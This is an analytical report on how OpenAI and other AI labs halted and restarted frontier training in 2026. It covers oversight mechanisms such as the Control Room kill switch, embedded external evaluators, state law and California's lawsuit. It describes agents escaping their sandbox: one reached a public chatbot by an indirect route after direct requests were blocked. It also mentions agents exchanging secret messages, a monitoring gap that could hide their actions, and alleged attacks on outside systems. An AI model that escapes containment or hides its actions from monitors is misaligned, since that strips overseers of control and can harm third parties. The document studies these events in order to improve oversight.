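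| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI | The public release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Unclear | No, a newspaper reported it, but the tests were OpenAI's own |

The two-week figure for August understates how much stopped. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said at the time that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. It is also unclear when the pause began. OpenAI announced it in mid-August, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, places its start in late July.

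In August OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down, so outsiders also can't tell whether the security director, the chief scientist or the oversight board made the decision, or whether anyone objected.

Shelving a release does not stop staff from using the model, so a board that learns a release has been shelved should decide about internal deployment at the same meeting.

### The September halt

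On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried other search engines and then a public chatbot, but the network blocked these direct requests. It then found an indirect route to the chatbot, sent it an easy question about France to test the connection, and asked it for help with the task 18 times, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

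Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent got through, and that a human reviewer began work three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

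OpenAI's August rule allowed staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but they took about two and a half hours. The rule may never have applied, because OpenAI later found similar escapes that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some of those cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it hadn't got out. A better trigger would be any contact with the outside, because an agent can get out without obtaining anything.

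OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, and other runs depended on similar network controls. OpenAI therefore also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

The announcement could have been clearer about scope. OpenAI's written report described a halt to inference (running a model to get output) "with tool-use (defined broadly)", but Micah Carroll, who leads some of its preparedness work, posted that "all inference" for those models had stopped. An engineer running a job without tools might have drawn different conclusions from the two statements. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when staff stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider halt later, so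 most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). It added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the escape. It also chose not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). This was cautious, since it meant giving up a model the company had already paid to train.

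The red-teaming revealed much more than the original gap. After July, OpenAI had cut most connections between its training environments and the internet but kept a few for jobs such as logging and authentication. Teams of AI agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, Business Standard reports. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and told the services' suppliers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

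A long list of repaired weaknesses is ambiguous evidence for restarting, because it could mean that the team has found nearly all of them or that many more remain. One way to tell is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. The total number of weaknesses is roughly the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number that both found. If the teams find 12 and 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16 of these, so about four remain. If only two are in common, the estimate rises to 60, of which they have found 20, and it would be rash to restart. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams of agents running on the same model would tend to find and miss the same weaknesses, which would make the estimate too low.

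OpenAI resumed on 1 October and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It based this decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The drawback is that models can't practise on the live web, which many of them will have to use after release. The rule is easier to check than a judgement about whether a particular model can be trusted online. But the run of 20 September was also meant to be offline, so the rule works only if the network keeps models off the internet.

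The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

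### Control Room

The failed switch in September was an engineering problem, and OpenAI announced an engineering fix on 9 November. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the research jobs that use the company's models and can stop any of those jobs.

Control Room gives each job an identity number when it starts. The job sends that number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to cancel the number. The engine then refuses every further request, so stopping the job doesn't depend on its own code. Raj explains that OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code varies from team to team and changes constantly, whereas the engines are few and fairly uniform.

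Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. A fault will sometimes stop harmless work. If the system were available 99.9 per cent of the time, researchers would lose about nine hours a year, a small loss compared with the benefit of a switch that an escaping agent can't defeat by crashing it. Researchers with a deadline may be tempted to run a model outside the system, and OpenAI says it continually checks for this.

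The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order. Control Room would have made almost no difference in September if staff had taken two and a half hours to decide. But monitors can now trigger the order without waiting for staff. If a monitor had given the order in September, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the agent got out, instead of nearly three hours after.

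Cancelling a job's permission can also leave the surrounding program running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. That program could include code an agent has already written, so the security staff still need a way to cut the network.

CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, nor has it said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Regular drills on randomly chosen ordinary jobs would show how reliable the switch is. They would also get staff used to stopping a colleague's work without treating it as an accusation.

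### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

An escape gives people an obvious reason to stop a project. Stopping is harder when the project's original purpose has disappeared but the work is going well.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought the only defence was for the Allies to have one too. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans had apparently given up their bomb project. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve.

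In an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to see the test before they joined any debate about using it. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers, and he thought most were content to let someone else decide. He was writing 40 years later about other people's motives, but Richard Feynman gave a similar account of his own. He had joined because of the German threat and didn't think to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

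Rotblat's departure might have prompted others to think again if they had known his reasons. But security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Although he showed that their file was unreliable, he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The money spent on the atomic bomb also made the project harder to stop. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned President Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success. He suggested a review by scientists unconnected with the project, because even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit that it had failed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the memo was silly and responded by giving Roosevelt a list of the distinguished scientists already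 working on the bomb, which did not address Byrnes's concern about their independence.

The case for continuing was stronger than Rotblat's story suggests. American officials had discussed using the bomb against Japan as early as May 1943, so the government still had reasons to build it after Rotblat's had lapsed. Someone weighing the war in the Pacific in late 1944 could reasonably have decided to go on. But nobody asked the scientists who had joined because of Germany to decide whether to continue, and most kept working without making that decision.

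An AI company can guard against this by writing down why it is approving a project and which facts would invalidate that reason. The approval should expire on a fixed date unless someone other than the scientific lead renews it. If the company approved the project because a rival was about to build the same system, the board should review the project early if it learns that the rival has paused.

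This would have been useful at OpenAI in July. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack, but many of the tasks were impossible, so the tests could measure very little. Before the tests restarted on 7 July, a reviewer could have asked whether they were still producing useful results. The reviewer could have answered that without knowing about the agents' secret messages, and the answer might have been enough to keep the tests switched off.

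### Do short pauses achieve anything?

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape about a month after the company announced them. Kahn concludes that the measures were insufficient, and he is clearly right about the network controls. The two-week pause and the 11-day halt lasted only 25 days in total, which should disappoint anyone who hoped that pausing would give alignment research time to catch up with the models.

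The pauses look more useful as time for repairs, though. In July, nobody at OpenAI responded to an escape, and 11 days passed before an alert led the company to stop the runs. In September, a reviewer was looking at the alert within 20 minutes of the escape. The wider monitoring OpenAI introduced during the summer probably accounts for much of the improvement. But Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to his questions about it. If Transluce is right, the company may have missed something more serious than the chatbot, or left it out of its account.

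A more general worry is that rivals can keep training while one company repairs its systems. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded at the time that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". A chief executive might say this whether or not he believed it, but OpenAI did accept the delay.

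Events that year made the worry about losing a lead to competitors look somewhat exaggerated. Anthropic announced its own halt within two weeks of OpenAI's, and separately delayed the start of new frontier training by six weeks. Meta delayed a model too, although Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down. An 11-day halt will not erase a lead of several months, and an ordinary technical fault could erase a lead of only a few days. The worry is much stronger for an open-ended pause, so Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge deserved a serious answer.

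The hardest objection to meet is that each company chooses its own conditions for restarting. In September OpenAI wrote the conditions, did the tests and decided that it had passed. A practical reason for this was that nobody else knew the systems well enough to act within days. OpenAI also published its conditions before it restarted, so outsiders could at least compare them with what it later said it had done. But "additional red-teaming" could mean a day of work or a month, and the condition doesn't specify what result would keep the models switched off.

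A company can improve how it decides to restart a project without waiting for a regulator. Within a day or two of stopping, it can state the conditions for restarting, and make them conditions the team could fail to meet. For example, it could require that two separate teams each spend a week looking for new ways the AI could escape and find none. If the team later wants to loosen a condition, the oversight board should have to agree and record why. The company should also announce a restart on the day it happens, since an outsider who hears about it three weeks later can't affect it.

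The conditions for restarting should depend on how serious the reason for the halt was. If every halt led to a board meeting, staff would hesitate to stop anything. If an alert turns out to be false, the security officer on duty should be able to let the run continue the same afternoon. After a confirmed escape, the board should decide, and the people who want to restart the run should have to show what has changed since it was stopped.

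## Letting outsiders check the decision

A company that chooses its own conditions for restarting a project also writes the public account of how it met them. Outsiders who want to check that account have to judge the decision by what people knew when they made it, because a reckless decision can turn out well and a careful one badly. They need four kinds of information:

- The evidence in front of the decision-maker, including the parts the company keeps secret.
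- The dissent, meaning who objected and what answer they got.
- The record of the decision, with the date, the scope, the reasons and the names of those who approved it.
- Later incidents, to compare with what the safety case predicted.

A published summary can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which readers of the public version had no way of knowing. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested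 that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

Companies seldom publish dissent, so an evaluator usually has to ask for it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The material included Anthropic's internal critique. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see.

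Outsiders also need to be involved early enough. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, such as whether the monitors cover every use. To check those procedures, Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, records and staff. Apollo has a commercial interest in this proposal because it markets itself as an embedded evaluator, but the July tests support its point about monitors.

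### The METR and Redwood pilot

OpenAI tried a small version of this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, while it was still dealing with the attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

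OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed.

METR had got better terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report states that, except where noted, none of the companies' redactions hid anything important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore trust the rest of the report despite the redactions. The summary of the OpenAI pilot could not include this assurance, although both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

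### The September pledges and the argument over publication

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

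Both companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators, and the main difficulty was publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes both companies as still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

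The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, especially since METR now works with both companies. One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets without restricting what the evaluators publish, so it seems much better than editorial control. But some facts are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety, such as a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and no staffing rule can settle who gets to publish those.

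### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Otherwise, Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

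Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. If Anthropic used the categories to hide an embarrassing finding, METR could tell readers that something relevant was missing.

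METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't remove them. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) made this objection a month before the agreement, when METR was only Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and too many friends at the companies. METR has disclosed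 that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

METR keeps some distance from AI companies. It takes no funding from them and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit (tokens). It was also willing to publish its disagreement with Anthropic over the factor of two. Gyges is right that METR has no power Anthropic couldn't take away, but a company that removed METR after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. The risk of looking that way is a real deterrent while the public is paying attention, but probably a weak one afterwards.

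### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving each a separate task. The terms differ a good deal, and thezvi quotes most of them at length.

| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, for comparison | Risks, incidents and practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Like a colleague, outside the excluded categories | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
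| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
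| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching training runs and finding faults by studying the inner workings of models | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

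Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed. It lets OpenAI withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

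This last rule is worth copying. A company has good reason to stop an assessor from printing an engineer's mistaken offhand remark. But a reader who learns that the company refused to confirm a statement knows what to ask more about.

Apollo will also have much more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, three people who spent six days on site in the summer. If Apollo's six researchers work full time for four months, they will put in about 24 person-months.

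Goodfire's work is useful, but it is hardly an outside check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's researchers helping with debugging and alignment during training runs, and thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Employee-level access, or something less

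Many AI safety researchers immediately complained that these terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

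Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that METR's study is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

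Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing safety.

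None of this is a claim that the access is like an employee's, so the critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Whether that difference in access matters depends on what outsiders are checking. Apollo can probably test whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developer without reading anyone's Slack messages, but finding out whether OpenAI ignored a warning might require reading them. thezvi's strongest criticism is that none of the four agreements covers the job Amodei put first, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

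The approved list matters most for that job. Suppose 200 people work on a model, three of them know about a serious problem, and assessors may talk to 20. If the 20 were chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the three would be 1 − (180 × 179 × 178) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198), or about 27 per cent. If anyone could approach the assessors in private, and each of the three had an even chance of doing so, the chance would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. OpenAI won't choose at random. If it lists the people who know most about the subject, the chance will be above 27 per cent, but a company that wanted to avoid trouble could reduce it to zero by leaving all three off the list.

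An assessor would need to hear about observations like the one an OpenAI team made in late May, which never reached the leaders of the July response. OpenAI could let any employee speak to any assessor about incidents, and keep the approved list only for conversations about model design.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that schemes for giving outside evaluators access "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. A company can fix this with little effort by having its oversight board read the evaluators' full report before it votes, and answer the main findings in writing.

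### What state law adds

OpenAI says its agreements also support its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, but the Accord isn't enforceable. State laws create some duties that a company cannot choose to drop.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, so outsiders can compare the company's decisions with the rules it says it follows. The Act also gives certain safety staff whistleblower protection, so they can take their objections outside the company.

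The Act's incident-reporting rules are narrower than they sound. As passed, they make loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the July agents qualified.

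From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. With such a short deadline, officials get a first account before the company has had weeks to polish it, though that account will often contain errors.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and California law provides for a registry of AI auditors. If an audit is compulsory, the company can't refuse to let outsiders in. But if the company still picks and pays the auditor, the auditor may not be independent, which is also a long-standing concern in financial auditing. A registry could reduce this problem by excluding firms with close ties to the developers. That would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, because many of the best have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

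### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed with its four assessors, California sued the company and the non-profit foundation that controls it. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta makes allegations that no court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable.
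- It broke its own internal policies, and it misled customers and the public about how well it contained and monitored its models.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

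The complaint also alleges that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, but this doesn't address the allegation about internal policies. That allegation may be the easiest to settle, since a court can compare a written policy with the records of what staff did.

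The figure of 80 is harder to interpret. The cases were not all attacks, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran. Eighty in 1,000 would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might indicate good monitoring. Punishing a company for the count alone would be a mistake, because other companies would respond by defining loss of control more narrowly or looking for it less carefully.

Foreseeability depends on who knew what, and when. The agents had reached the internet before the attack, which supports the state's case. But the people who restarted the tests on 7 July thought they had repaired the fault, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The order of events is also disputed. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an internal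 alert that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face.

METR's August inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. The November agreements cover some of the safeguards, but not the investigation or whether OpenAI followed its own policies. A court could resolve these questions, because in a lawsuit the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, including people who would never appear on an approved list. But a case can take years, may end in a private settlement, and gives staff a reason to stop writing down their worries.

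California is asking for abatement (an order to end a public nuisance), an injunction and civil penalties. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting every customer whom OpenAI misled. The injunction could still matter more than the penalties, because a judge could, for example, order OpenAI to keep its monitors running on every test and punish it for disobeying.

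### A checklist for judging one decision

The table below collects the questions an outsider can use to test a single decision to go ahead. The last column applies them to OpenAI's restart of training on 1 October 2026.

A company may have good reasons not to answer a question, so a missing answer doesn't prove that its decision was bad. But outsiders shouldn't rely on an approval if nobody could have refused it, or if the company set its standard after seeing the results, however good the evidence looks. For the October restart, outsiders can check what OpenAI approved much more easily than how it decided.

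| Question | What to ask for | The restart of 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the company approve? | The written approval, naming the models, the tools and the expiry date | Frontier training without live internet access |
| Who decided, and who could have refused? | Names, votes and reporting lines | Unclear |
| Did the company set its standard before it saw the results? | Dated conditions that the project could have failed | Partly; it published conditions, but no pass mark for the attempts to break the system |
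| What did the decision-maker read? | The full safety case and test reports | Outsiders have only OpenAI's summary |
| Who objected, and what answer did they get? | Written dissents and replies | Unclear |
| Did anyone without a stake check the evidence? | An independent report that explains its redactions | OpenAI did the tests and judged the results itself |
| Could someone stop the work at once afterwards? | The name of the person with stop authority, and records of drills | The automatic stop had failed on 20 September, and OpenAI announced Control Room only on 9 November |
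| When did outsiders find out? | The date of the announcement | 23 October, three weeks later |
| What has gone wrong since? | A log of incidents and near misses, with the number of runs | Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI to tell them |
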